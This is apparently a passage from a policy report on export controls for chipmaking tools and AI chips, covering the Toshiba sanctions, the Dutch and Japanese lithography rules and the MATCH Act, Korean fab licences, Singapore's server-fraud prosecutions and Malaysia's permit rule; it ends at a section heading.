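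The Reagan administration opposed mandatory sanctions. In *Department of State Position Papers on Mandatory Trade Sanctions* (Office of Management and Budget, 1987), it warned of retaliation and argued that allies would have less reason to cooperate if they faced costly sanctions anyway. In a public statement (Reagan Library, 1987), the White House said the real problem was weak national control systems, which only the allied governments could fix.

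American electronics companies that depended on Toshiba's components also lobbied against a full ban, and the final sanctions were far narrower. The 1988 trade act and an executive order barred US government agencies from buying from Toshiba, Kongsberg or the two subsidiaries for three years, with some exceptions. The import ban covered only Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading company, which Norway had already moved to close. Toshiba itself could still sell televisions and computers to American consumers.

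### Did Japan enforce its new law?

Before 1987, Japan enforced COCOM's lists on a doubtful legal basis. In 1969 the trade ministry refused to let the organisers of an industrial exhibition take 19 items to China, and they sued. The government argued that ignoring COCOM could bring economic retaliation from the United States and other allies, so the refusal protected Japan's economy. The law then allowed export restrictions only for economic reasons, and the Tokyo District Court held that a security measure with indirect economic effects did not qualify. The ministry kept enforcing the lists as before, and exporters rarely challenged it.

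The 1987 amendments to the Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Control Law gave the ministry explicit power to restrict exports for the sake of international peace and security. They also raised the penalties. The Nomos Corporation, a Washington firm that reviewed the reforms in about 1990, recorded these changes:

| | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum prison term | 3 years | 5 years |
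| Maximum fine | ¥1 million or 3 times the value of the goods | ¥2 million or 5 times the value |
| Longest ban on exporting | 1 year | 3 years |
| Time limit for prosecution | 3 years | 5 years |
| Attempted illegal export | Not an offence under the export law | An offence |
| Trade ministry staff for export licensing and strategic trade | 40 | 103 |

The longer time limit addressed the reason Toshiba Machine had escaped prosecution over the machines. The ministry also began to require that each licence application include the original sales contract, with a clause making the sale subject to government approval. Without that clause, an exporter facing a penalty for late delivery might be tempted to ship without a licence. Nearly 2,200 companies set up internal control programmes.

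Prosecutions also increased. Japan had publicly prosecuted no more than three export-control cases in the 35 years before Toshiba Machine, but by about 1990 it had punished at least five more. The ministry had previously uncovered most violations itself, but in one of the new cases, over nuclear-related material carried to East Germany, the police started the investigation and then consulted the ministry.

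The new penalties were still mostly theoretical. The National Academies' *Punishment of Foreign Exchange Law COCOM-related Export Violations* (1990) lists a trading company that illegally exported ¥17.6 million of computer memory. The company and its managing director were each fined ¥200,000, and the company lost its right to export for one month. The Christian Science Monitor found that the trade ministry still decided whether the Foreign Ministry saw a case.

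US pressure led to a much better law, a larger staff and somewhat more enforcement in Japan. But the Japanese government still opposed any extraterritorial use of national law, including its own, and claimed no formal power over re-exports. It sometimes worked around this limit by licensing a sale only if the exporter's contract required the buyer to ask the exporter before reselling.

### Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking equipment

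The later dispute with the Netherlands and Japan concerns the machines that make chips. A lithography machine uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which are used for the most advanced chips. It also leads the market for older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. The best DUV machines, called immersion machines, place a layer of water between the lens and the silicon to print finer detail.

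During Trump's first term, ASML was due to send an EUV machine to a Chinese customer. US law did not cover the sale because the machine contained too little US technology, so Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, and US officials showed the Dutch an intelligence assessment. The Dutch export licence lapsed and the machine never left, according to *Strip the MATCH Act From the Defense Bill*, a newsletter article by Amuse on X. No EUV machine has gone to China with Dutch permission since.

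In January 2023 the Netherlands and Japan reached an unpublished understanding with the United States on wider controls. Japan's rule, which took effect in July 2023, requires licences for 23 types of chipmaking equipment used for cleaning, coating, heating, etching, lithography and testing. The Dutch rule followed in September and covered fewer types, including ASML's better immersion lithography machines and some equipment for depositing thin layers on silicon. An immersion machine needed a licence if its "overlay", the accuracy with which it lines up one layer of a chip on another, was 1.5 nanometres (billionths of a metre) or less.

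Neither rule names China. The Dutch rule requires a licence for any destination outside the European Union. Japan's applies to all destinations but has a simpler procedure for 42 friendly countries and territories, so it is not very neutral. Both governments had practical reasons for this wording. World trade law generally forbids discrimination between trading partners, and a government that relies on the law's security exception may have to defend doing so. Naming China would also have invited retaliation, which the Dutch experienced anyway in 2025 in a dispute over the chipmaker Nexperia. A general licence requirement also lets officials approve a sale to a Chinese factory that makes simple chips while refusing one to a factory that makes AI processors.

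Outsiders can't easily tell how strict the controls are, because that depends on licensing decisions that governments seldom publish. One became public on 1 January 2024, when ASML announced that the Dutch government had partly revoked a licence for immersion machines, affecting a small number of customers in China. The Dutch controls do stop some sales, but China's share of ASML's equipment sales still rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America’s new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. Chinese factories were buying large numbers of the DUV machines that the controls still allowed.

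The United States wanted a stricter limit than the Dutch one. In October 2023 it extended its own licence requirement to two older ASML immersion machines, the NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i, when they were bound for certain advanced Chinese factories. In September 2024 the Netherlands lowered its threshold to include both models. It might not have chosen this restriction otherwise, but the change meant that the Dutch government regained from Washington the power to decide each licence application.

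According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, US rules have barred Americans from servicing equipment in advanced Chinese chip factories since October 2022, while the Netherlands and Japan still allow their companies to do so. Lithography machines need regular maintenance and spare parts, so access to servicing greatly affects how long the machines already in China will keep working.

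### A deadline for allies: the MATCH Act

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, which members of both parties introduced in Congress in April 2026, would set allies a deadline to close these gaps. Its main targets are ASML and the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. It would also affect Tokyo Electron, a Japanese maker of other chipmaking tools, and cover nearly all DUV immersion machines.

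Under the Senate version, US officials would have 150 days to get allies to adopt matching controls, with one possible extension of up to 90 days. If officials certified that an ally had not adopted them, that diplomacy had been exhausted and that delay was causing material harm, the Commerce Department would have to impose the US controls on that ally's equipment. The House version, which the Foreign Affairs Committee approved 36 to 8, bars officials from using a waiver to accept allied rules that are weaker in practice. It also names five Chinese companies whose factories the controls must cover, as Tom's Hardware reports.

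Under existing US law, the president need only seek similar controls from allies "to the extent possible". Amuse on X, which opposes the bill, argues that a fixed standard would weaken the president's bargaining position because he could no longer accept a partial offer in exchange for something else.

The sponsors reply that the current arrangement is unfair to American toolmakers, which face stricter controls than their foreign competitors. Senator Pete Ricketts also called existing US controls a "patchwork of entity-based restrictions" that China evades through front companies (Office of Senator Ricketts, 2026). There is evidence that the remaining sales matter. By one estimate in the Hindustan Times article, Chinese factories have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, uses such machines to make Huawei's AI processors.

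The same article gives several reasons for caution. Industry insiders estimate that only about 40% of the chips SMIC makes this way are usable, compared with the usual 80%, and one analyst thinks SMIC cannot shrink its circuits further with the tools it has. China makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and it would need new DUV machines to make more. Sales to China help pay for ASML's research. A ban would also give Chinese toolmakers more customers, and their share of the home market has already grown from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026.

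The Dutch government has called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). On 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers. Germany has its own interest because the ASML suppliers Zeiss and Trumpf are German. EU trade commissioner Maros Sefcovic said, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed," according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (Xinhua, 2026), a Chinese state news agency report based on Politico's coverage.

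Sefcovic added that European controls were effective and that there was "no leakage". He may well be right about smuggling, but the sponsors object mainly to machines that ASML sells and services legally, so better enforcement of the Dutch rule would not satisfy them.

Japan has at least as much to lose commercially as the Netherlands. China provided 19% of ASML's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and Tokyo Electron depends on China even more. Japan's controls already cover more types of equipment than the first Dutch rule did, but allowing servicing in China would still fall short of the US standard.

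The bill was not yet law in early December 2026, but its chances had improved sharply. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the congressional leaders to agree to attach it to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Negotiators had also softened the proposal so that ASML and other toolmakers could service restricted machines in China with US permission. Earlier drafts banned that servicing outright, which is part of the reason IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) estimated that up to $9 billion in sales was at risk. The Dutch prime minister, Rob Jetten, planned to raise the bill with Trump at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December.

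### US permission for Korean factories in China

South Korea's two big memory-chip makers, Samsung and SK Hynix, are vulnerable in a different way because they own large factories in China. Samsung makes flash memory, used for storage, in Xi'an, and SK Hynix makes DRAM, the working memory of computers, in Wuxi. These factories depend on American equipment and need a steady supply of spare parts and replacement tools. Since October 2022, US rules have restricted the supply of such equipment to advanced chip factories in China, including foreign-owned ones.

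The Biden administration gave the two companies a one-year exemption and then, in 2023, "validated end-user" status. The status had no expiry date and allowed suppliers to send approved equipment to the listed factories without a separate licence for each shipment. In August 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would revoke the status, effective 31 December. The Diplomat's *US Policy Shift Complicates South Korean Semiconductor Operations in China* (2025) described the change as a threat to the factories' long-term survival. Fortune (2025) reported that TSMC lost the same status for its factory in Nanjing.

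The companies then faced having to apply separately for every shipment. BIS expected the change to bring about 1,000 more licence applications a year. In September US officials proposed a compromise to South Korea, a yearly "site license" for each factory, according to TrendForce's *Samsung, SK hynix Escape Worst-Case as China VEU Ends* (2025). The US government approved annual licences for 2026 one day before the old status ended, as Tom's Hardware's *U.S. grants Samsung and SK hynix 2026 licenses for chipmaking tool shipments* reports.

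The licences are for maintaining existing production. BIS had said in August 2025 that it did not intend to approve equipment for expanding the factories or upgrading their technology. A memory factory that cannot upgrade gradually loses value, because competitors elsewhere keep lowering their cost per bit. The companies must also reapply every year (SiliconANGLE, *Samsung, SK Hynix receive US approval to ship American chipmaking gear*, 2025). The United States can therefore change the terms or let the permission end each December without passing a new rule or accusing anyone of an offence.

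This gives the United States strong leverage over South Korea as well as its companies, since memory chips are among the country's main exports. The revocation came four days after President Lee Jae-myung met Trump in Washington, while the two governments were still negotiating over tariffs and Korean investment in the United States. The timing does not prove that the Trump administration was using the factories as leverage in those talks, but the Korean negotiators could hardly ignore them.

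South Korea has its own reasons to guard its chip technology, and it prosecutes people who take it to China. But the United States enforces the limits on the Chinese factories through its own toolmakers and the companies' need for next year's licence, without relying on Korean law or officials.

### What could each state bargain with?

Cutting off these factories completely would have hurt the United States too. SK Hynix and Samsung make the high-speed memory that Nvidia puts beside its processors. A sudden closure in Wuxi or Xi'an would have raised memory prices and sent Chinese buyers to Chinese manufacturers. This is probably why the US government kept the factories from upgrading their technology but let production continue.

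Toshiba's American customers protected it in a similar way in 1988, when they helped to narrow the sanctions. The Netherlands has the strongest product, because no other company can replace ASML's EUV machines. The United States could not credibly threaten to stop buying them, because Intel and TSMC need them to make advanced chips for American customers. But ASML needs American parts, including the light sources its US subsidiary makes, and this lets the United States apply its law to the machines.

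Having national controls also gave the Netherlands and Japan some protection. In December 2024 BIS extended the foreign direct product rule to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment, but it exempted equipment exported from these two countries. South Korea, Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia got no exemption. The exemption is a clearer reward for alignment than anything in the November 2026 US rule. The MATCH Act would make it conditional on matching US controls in full, including on servicing, where Dutch and Japanese policies have so far differed from US policy.

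Among the states without an alliance, Taiwan has the most comparable bargaining power, because US chip designers have few alternatives to TSMC. Singapore and Malaysia have less, because American firms could replace their data centres and trading companies with ones in other countries.

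## How does Singapore prosecute diversion without enforcing US controls?

Singapore leaves enforcement of US chip controls to the United States, but prosecutes people who lie in Singapore to evade them. In the main case so far, prosecutors accuse executives of a Singapore technology group of falsely telling server makers that the group would use the servers itself. By November 2026, prosecutors had charged five people and six companies, and no case had reached a verdict.

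### Which Singapore laws could apply to an AI server?

The Ministry of Home Affairs restated the government's position on 12 November 2026 in *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). Singapore "does not enforce unilateral export controls imposed by other countries", but it does not condone companies using their association with Singapore to get round them "through fraud or dishonest practices". Singapore can prosecute such evasion only when it involves fraud or dishonesty. A company that breaks a US control without deceiving anyone has ignored the government's advice to respect such controls but has probably committed no offence in Singapore.

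In April 2025, the trade ministry and Singapore Customs told companies to take active steps to comply with export controls on advanced semiconductors, according to Mondaq's *The United States And Singapore Signal More Robust Export Control Enforcement*. US and Singaporean officials have also jointly briefed companies on how the US rules apply to them.

The Strategic Goods (Control) Act regulates sensitive exports, but it fits AI chips badly because its control list lacks the US performance threshold. The list does cover computers above a certain speed, but it measures speed on the 64-bit arithmetic used in scientific simulation, while AI mostly uses shorter numbers. Some AI servers may exceed the limit anyway. The Act's "catch-all" provision covers unlisted goods if the seller knows or suspects they are for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or for missiles to deliver them, so it does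 not cover chips sold to a Chinese company for training a chatbot.

Two more general laws, the Customs Act and the Regulation of Imports and Exports Act, require traders to make truthful declarations for AI servers, as for other goods. Customs officers began looking for offences under both laws in February 2025 (Singapore Police Force, *Three Men To Be Charged For Fraud By False Representation*, 2025). A few days later, the home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, said that declarations about the servers' final destination might have been inaccurate. If so, he argued, Singapore's own agencies "would have been defrauded" (Ministry of Home Affairs, *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam, Minister for Home Affairs*, 2025).

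By November 2026, police had announced no charges under these three Acts. Prosecutors have relied mainly on the Penal Code, and on what the buyers told their suppliers.

### What must prosecutors prove?

The main charge is fraud by false representation, under section 424B of the Penal Code. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Commencement of Section 424B of the Penal Code* (2023) explains that the section, unlike Singapore's older cheating offences, does not require a deceived victim. Parliament passed it in 2019, partly in response to the LIBOR scandal, in which bankers submitted false figures to manipulate a benchmark interest rate and investigators struggled to show who had relied on those figures. The section came into force on 28 July 2023, about four months before the first server purchases in the case.

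For a server purchase, prosecutors must prove that the accused told the supplier, directly or by implication, that a particular company would be the end user. They must also prove that this was untrue or misleading, that the accused knew it was or might be, and that the accused acted fraudulently or dishonestly. The text of the section in LawPlayer's *Fraud by false representation, non-disclosure or abuse of position* does not require the statement to be "material", so a false statement could be a crime even if Dell would have sold the servers anyway.

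Honest mistakes and ordinary contract disputes are not offences. A company that meant to keep its servers but sold them six months later after a project collapsed would have a good defence. The prosecution therefore needs evidence of what the buyer intended when it placed the order, such as an earlier agreement to resell.

Prosecutors do not need to prove that a server contained an advanced AI chip or that US law required a licence. This helps them because in March 2025 Shanmugam could say only that the servers "may contain" Nvidia chips.

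### The Aperia case

The investigation began with an anonymous tip-off, which Shanmugam said did not come from any government. He also said the United States had made no request. On 26 February 2025 police and customs officers raided 22 locations and arrested nine people. The next day prosecutors charged three men with fraud: Alan Wei Zhaolun, chief executive of the Aperia group; Aaron Woon Guo Jie, its head of sales; and Li Ming, a Chinese national who police say controlled a separate company, Luxuriate Your Life.

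Wei and Woon each first faced one charge over purchases from Dell. On 6 March prosecutors added a second charge against each man over purchases from Supermicro in 2024, alleging a false promise that the goods would go only to the authorised end users, as Free Malaysia Today's *Singapore adds charges for duo held in server fraud case* (2025) reports. A week later prosecutors told the court that the case involved transactions worth US$390 million, according to The Edge Malaysia's *Singapore prosecutors say US server fraud case involves US$390m of transactions* (2025).

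Prosecutors then charged no one else for more than a year. On 2 April 2026 they accused Aperia's chief financial officer, Jenny Lim, of conspiring with Wei and Woon to deceive Dell by falsely stating that Aperia International would be the end user of the servers (the Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026)).

Prosecutors expanded the case in July 2026. The Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026) describes a conspiracy from November 2023 to February 2025 that also involved a third supplier, Asus of Taiwan. Lim and Woon now faced eight fraud charges each, and Wei was to face similar ones. Prosecutors also charged companies for the first time, namely Luxuriate Your Life and three companies in the Aperia group. They allege that Li falsely told Supermicro twice in November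 2023 that he worked for Luxuriate Your Life and that it planned to keep the servers and rent them out.

On 13 November 2026, prosecutors charged a fifth man, Shi Bingzhe, with money laundering, along with two companies where he was a senior officer, Superphi and NJ Global Financial. The companies allegedly bought 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions between May 2024 and February 2025, according to Infobae's *Singapur acusa a un quinto implicado en el caso de los servidores* (2026).

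The maximum penalties for each charge are as follows. One defendant can face many charges.

| Offence | Defendants | Maximum penalty per charge |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud by false representation | Wei, Woon, Lim, Li | 20 years in prison, a fine, or both |
| Fraud by false representation, by a company | Three Aperia companies, Luxuriate Your Life | A fine |
| Money laundering | Wei, Woon, Lim, Shi | 10 years, S$500,000, or both |
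| Money laundering, by a company | Superphi, NJ Global Financial | S$1 million or twice the criminal benefit, whichever is higher |
| Running a company for a fraudulent purpose | Li | 7 years, S$15,000, or both |
| Helping someone to access a company's bank account without authority | Li | 2 years, S$5,000, or both |
| Helping a director to neglect his duties | Li | 12 months or S$5,000 |

The allegations remain unproved. Wei, Woon, Lim and Li had not entered pleas at the start of July 2026, according to *Singapore police say AI chip fraud suspects face additional fraud* (2026). The Edge Singapore reports that the Aperia companies deny the allegations and say that they and Wei are cooperating. Wei's lawyer has called the charges mistaken. Shi and his two companies are due back in court on 4 January 2027, and he must wear an electronic tag until then.

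### Why add money-laundering charges?

A fraud charge applies only to the people and companies behind the false statement. Laundering charges can also apply to the profits and to anyone who later deals in the goods.

The July charges mostly concern profits. Prosecutors allege that Wei received about S$5.8 million in his personal accounts, of which about S$3.2 million came from crime, and that he put about S$38 million more in criminal proceeds into a house worth about S$55 million. Lim and Woon each allegedly received about S$1.2 million, of which about S$1 million came from crime. The alleged criminal proceeds total around S$43 million if prosecutors have not counted any of the money twice.

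Police have barred the sale of the house and seized about S$1 million from bank accounts. The order keeps the house available until the trial is over, but taking it from its owner would require a further court decision. The assets police have secured are worth more than the three executives' alleged proceeds.

The November charges go further by treating the servers themselves as the proceeds of Aperia's alleged fraud. Prosecutors say that Shi's companies had reasonable grounds to believe this when they bought the servers, but do not accuse him of lying to Dell. CNA's *Fifth person charged in Singapore over alleged fraud conspiracy* reports that Shi faces one charge per transaction for consenting to the purchases.

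If the courts accept this theory, a trader in Singapore could go to prison for buying servers that somebody else obtained by deception, even if the trader never spoke to the manufacturer. Other traders would then have a strong reason to ask how a seller got its stock. The companies' fines, at twice the criminal benefit, could reach roughly S$258 million if a court counted the servers' full value of about S$129 million. But the November case depends on the earlier charges. It would fail if a court found that Aperia committed no fraud, because the servers would then not be criminal proceeds.

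### What was in the 917 servers?

Fakti reports that the 917 servers were worth just over US$100 million in total, or about US$110,000 each. In 2024 an H100 commonly sold for US$25,000 or more, so the eight in a typical AI server cost at least US$200,000 before any other parts. The 917 are therefore unlikely to have all been eight-chip H100 servers sold at market prices.

The average price does not rule out a large number of controlled chips. If 370 of the servers each held eight H100s and cost US$250,000, and the other 547 were ordinary machines at US$15,000 each, the total would still be about US$100 million, and the shipment would include nearly 3,000 H100s. The servers could also have held fewer chips each, or older ones, or the invoices might have understated their price. Singapore's authorities claim only that the servers may have contained Nvidia chips, and the fraud charges do not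 depend on whether they did.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Prosecutors in the Aperia case have defendants in Singapore and specific statements made to suppliers. They have had much less to base a case on with Megaspeed, which began as part of a Chinese games business. Megaspeed and its affiliates imported at least US$4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023 and November 2025, according to Bloomberg figures in HeadTopics' *Megaspeed Blacklisted by US for Nvidia Chip Diversion Suspicions*. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

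The United States was the first to investigate Megaspeed. Its Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to the company, according to The Business Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says it began in 2024* (2026). Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. The Justice Department later took the lead in a criminal investigation, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026).

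Singapore's police and customs began their own investigation in February 2025. The Home Affairs Ministry says they did not know of the US interest until 24 June, when BIS officials carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed with the company's consent. Alice Huang, then its chief executive, was present. Singapore's police interviewed her the same day and impounded her passport, because she did not live in Singapore and might leave.

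Police suspected that companies under investigation had falsely declared where servers were going. The companies had bought the servers and exported them through Singapore to Malaysia. Police wanted to know whether the servers had then gone somewhere else, which they could not determine from records in Singapore.

In February 2026 the police, after consulting the Attorney-General's Chambers, concluded that they did not have enough evidence that Huang had committed an offence over the declarations, but that she had knowingly given them inaccurate information to play down her role at Megaspeed. For this she received a stern warning and a ban on returning to Singapore. A stern warning takes the place of prosecution and is not a conviction. She got her passport back on 26 February and left that day.

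The decision came under heavy scrutiny in November 2026, after reports that US intelligence suspected Huang of working for China, which Beijing denies, and that she had had an affair with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. The ministry replied that it had handled other cases in a similar way. Police had already held her passport for eight months, and they probably could not have kept it indefinitely without charging her. But her departure was a setback for the investigation. Megaspeed and six other people are still being investigated, and none of the six has been in Singapore since the investigation began.

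Li Ming, the Aperia defendant, is still in Singapore and may know a great deal about Megaspeed. He took part in major decisions at the company, according to unnamed sources in *The Alice Huang associate accused of funneling Nvidia chips to China*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times. The charges against him do not mention Megaspeed, and his lawyers declined to comment.

The US government could act without proving an offence, and on 23 November 2026 BIS put Megaspeed, its parent company Swiftdata and five other companies on the Entity List. A BIS spokesman has since said that exporting any advanced AI chip to Megaspeed is unlawful, wherever it was made, according to Gulf News' *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*. He was rejecting an argument by Chris McGuire, a former official, that the listing misses foreign-made chips.

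However, a listing applies to named companies, and their staff can move to new ones. Unnamed sources told the Wall Street Journal that Megaspeed's team now runs Novagate Cloud, a company founded in 2025, according to Kommersant's summary of the report, *WSJ узнала личность главного участника скандала с Nvidia*. The Journal found documents showing that Novagate's Malaysian unit received equipment with Nvidia chips worth at least US$300 million between January and May 2026.

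### What if nobody lies to the supplier?

Prosecuting false statements to suppliers lets Singapore act against diversion without adopting US policy. Its courts don't have to decide whether a chip exceeds the US threshold. The charges over what Aperia told Dell were unaffected when the United States relaxed its policy on H200 exports to China in January 2026. The government can also tell Beijing that it is protecting suppliers and Singapore's reputation, and that it would have brought the same charges if the servers had gone to any other country. Taiwan's prosecutors have used forgery charges in a similar way.

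But the method works only if someone has made a false statement. If the supplier asks no questions, the buyer gives no false answers. If the buyer admits that it will resell the servers and the supplier sells them anyway, both may have broken US law, but Singapore has no fraud to prosecute.

A supplier's own staff may also know the real destination. In March 2026, US authorities arrested Supermicro's co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, and two others for allegedly sending about US$2.5 billion of servers to China through a front company in Southeast Asia, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore, US commit to continue discussions on Megaspeed case*. Supermicro itself faces no US charges, and nothing public connects these allegations to the Aperia purchases. But if someone senior at a supplier knew the truth, a defendant accused of deceiving that supplier could argue that it was not deceived. This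 argument might not succeed, because section 424B does not require a deceived victim, but it would make dishonesty harder to prove.

Singapore could avoid these difficulties by putting AI chips on its own control list. Shanmugam said in March 2025 that existing laws were adequate and the problem was enforcement, though he did not rule out changing them. Requiring a local permit would make it much easier to prosecute a sale made openly to China. It would also bring Singapore close to enforcing a US policy it says it does not enforce, and officials would have to revise the list whenever the US changed its threshold.

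The November 2026 US rule may strengthen Singapore's current method of prosecuting diversion without any change in Singapore law. Exporters applying for the new licences must find out who will use the chips and, for large data centres, consider who has remote access. Buyers will therefore have to make more written statements to their suppliers, and a dishonest statement made in Singapore could be a crime under section 424B.

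### Evidence held abroad

Even when a declared destination is clearly false, this can be difficult to prove from Singapore. Police may need the supplier's records from the United States and delivery records from Malaysia. They also cannot themselves collect evidence in China, such as the Megaspeed-linked rack found in Shanghai.

In November 2026, the Home Affairs Ministry complained publicly that US authorities had given Singapore's police "limited information or assistance". It said that Supermicro had given limited cooperation, so police and prosecutors asked US authorities for help at a meeting on 7 July 2025. Since September 2025, the police have repeated the request several times to the Justice Department and the FBI. Asked later whether Washington had done enough, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong replied, "We did ask for some information. Not all of it was forthcoming."

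US officials have not publicly answered the complaint. The State Department told The Straits Times it had nothing to add, and the FBI did not respond. The Justice Department referred the newspaper to its statement on Liaw's arrest, which suggests a possible explanation. US investigators were probably building their case against Liaw while Singapore was asking for Supermicro's records, and may not have wanted to share evidence or reveal what they were looking for. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, declined to speculate but acknowledged that law enforcement agencies often have reasons for withholding information, CNA reports.

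It is also unclear how much the missing records mattered. The ministry did not say that they would have justified charging Huang. Supermicro's files might show what a buyer promised, but not necessarily where a server went after it reached Malaysia. Singapore said it had also asked the destination countries for information, but did not disclose what it received.

On 24 November 2026, the day after the Entity List decision, Prime Minister Wong said that Singapore was working with the US administration on information sharing and on "a mechanism where America can do its own enforcement". Wong Pei Ting (2026) reports in *S’pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues* that the two governments are also trying to establish who used the chips that Megaspeed bought. The plan fits Singapore's existing policy. In February 2025, its second trade minister, Tan See Leng,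 told parliament that customs officers assist foreign investigators "to the extent our law permits".

On 1 December Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, praised Singapore's "responsiveness" and said Washington wanted it to shape the standard for trusted AI data centres, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Singapore as setting the standard for AI data centres*. But Singapore is still one of the five countries that need licences.

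Neither government has published the mechanism's terms, including which records it would cover and whether the United States would have to share information in return. As Wong described it, the mechanism would mainly help US investigators enforce US law. Singapore's police, who needed records from the United States in the Megaspeed case, would benefit only if the mechanism also gave them a quicker way to get such records.

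## How does Malaysia's permit rule work, and where does it fail?

Malaysia, unlike Singapore, has a control written specifically for advanced AI chips. Since 14 July 2025, the trade ministry, MITI, has told companies to notify it before sending such chips out of the country, and to get a permit if it asks for one. Customs officers have since seized two large shipments of AI servers at Kuala Lumpur International Airport. But the rule relies on a law against weapons of mass destruction, which may not cover a sale to an ordinary Chinese company. The government also doesn't know which chips have entered the country.

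### A weapons law applied to AI chips

The permit rule is based on the Strategic Trade Act 2010. The Act is meant to control trade in arms and in other goods that could help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to the Parliament of Malaysia's *Strategic Trade Bill 2010* (2010).

Under the Act, the trade minister adds an item to the Strategic Items List by publishing an order in the government gazette. After that, nobody may export the item, transship it or bring it through Malaysia in transit without a permit. Prosecutors must prove that the item was on the list and that the trader had no permit, but they don't have to prove how the buyer intended to use it.

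MITI used section 12 of the Act, a "catch-all" provision for unlisted goods, instead of listing AI chips. The section applies to anyone who knows, has reason to believe or has been told by the authorities that an item "will or may be used for a restricted activity". That person must notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping, and the authorities then decide whether the shipment can go ahead and whether it needs a permit. A restricted activity means supporting weapons of mass destruction or their delivery systems, or doing business with people who do.

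| | Goods on the Strategic Items List (section 9) | Advanced AI chips (section 12) |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers the duty | The item is on the list | The exporter knows of, suspects or has been told of a weapons-related use |
| First step | Apply for a permit | Notify MITI 30 days ahead |
| Maximum penalty for a deliberate offence | 10 years in prison, RM10 million, or both; RM20 million for a company | The same |
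| Maximum penalty for an unintentional offence | 5 years in prison, RM5 million, or both; RM10 million for a company | The same |

Listing the chips would therefore not raise the penalties, but it would make a case much easier to prove.

The penalties used to be far harsher because the 2010 Act set the same figures as minimums. A company that deliberately broke the law faced a fine of at least RM20 million (about US$5 million). The Parliament of Malaysia's *Strategic Trade (Amendment) Act 2017* (2017) turned the minimums into maximums to make the law easier on trade. It also let officials settle some offences for up to half the maximum fine, with the public prosecutor's consent. This option has been available for unintentional offences since June 2022, according to MITI's web page *Strategic Trade Act (STA) 2010*. A company that had carelessly shipped AI servers could then pay at most RM5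 million and avoid a trial.

### Who has to notify MITI?

MITI has published three documents on the rule, and they differ on when an exporter must give notice. The narrowest is the rule itself, *Directive of the Strategic Trade Controller No. 1/2025* (2025). It repeats the test in section 12, so an exporter must give notice only if it knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that the chips are for a restricted activity.

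The press statement from the same day, MITI's *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), says that "all" exports, transshipments and transits of these chips need a permit. Most news reports describe the rule this way. A later guide for companies, MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025*, also omits the weapons test. It calls for notification whenever a chip meets the technical threshold, or when the exporter cannot tell whether it does.

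Malaysia's threshold copies the US one, as Baker McKenzie's *Malaysia introduces new export control directive for advanced AI chips* points out. It covers any data-centre chip with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, and some less powerful chips if their performance is high for their size. Nvidia's H100, at about 15,800, is well above the limit. The Directive also covers servers that contain such chips. It does not limit the rule to US products, so a Huawei processor above the threshold would fall under it, although the press statement mentions only chips of US origin.

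The rule applies to freight forwarders and other intermediaries as well as to the chips' owners. The notification form covers the chip model and quantity, the end user's name and address, and the final destination. Companies with an approved compliance programme can apply for one permit to cover several shipments.

Anyone applying for a permit must also attach a re-export licence from the country where the chips originated. For Nvidia chips going to China, that normally means a BIS licence, which is subject to a presumption of denial. An exporter who follows Malaysia's procedure honestly must therefore satisfy US policy as well. Singapore does not require such a licence to be attached for AI chips.

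The difference between the three documents matters a great deal for smugglers, though, because they do not fill in the form. The Act makes it an offence to fail to notify when section 12 requires it. If the narrow reading is correct, a trader who secretly sends H100s to a Chinese online retailer has broken US law and ignored MITI's guideline, but may not have committed an offence under section 12.

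A lawyer quoted in W.Media's *Malaysia's chip restrictions still stay despite lifting of ban* takes the narrow view but adds that an exporter claiming ignorance must be able to show that it investigated the buyer and the intended use. MITI could argue for a broader reading, because Section 12 also applies to people whom the authorities have told that an item "may" be used for weapons, and the Directive arguably told the whole industry that.

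The narrow reading is probably right. The broader reading would make the Directive's own test of knowledge or suspicion pointless. MITI also issued an almost identical directive on ball bearings in December 2024, and it is very unlikely to have wanted 30 days' notice of every ball bearing that leaves Malaysia. Even on the narrow reading, the words about doing business with people engaged in weapons work could cover a sale to a Chinese company with missile contracts. Malaysia's courts do not appear to have ruled on the point.

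### Two seizures in the airport's free zone

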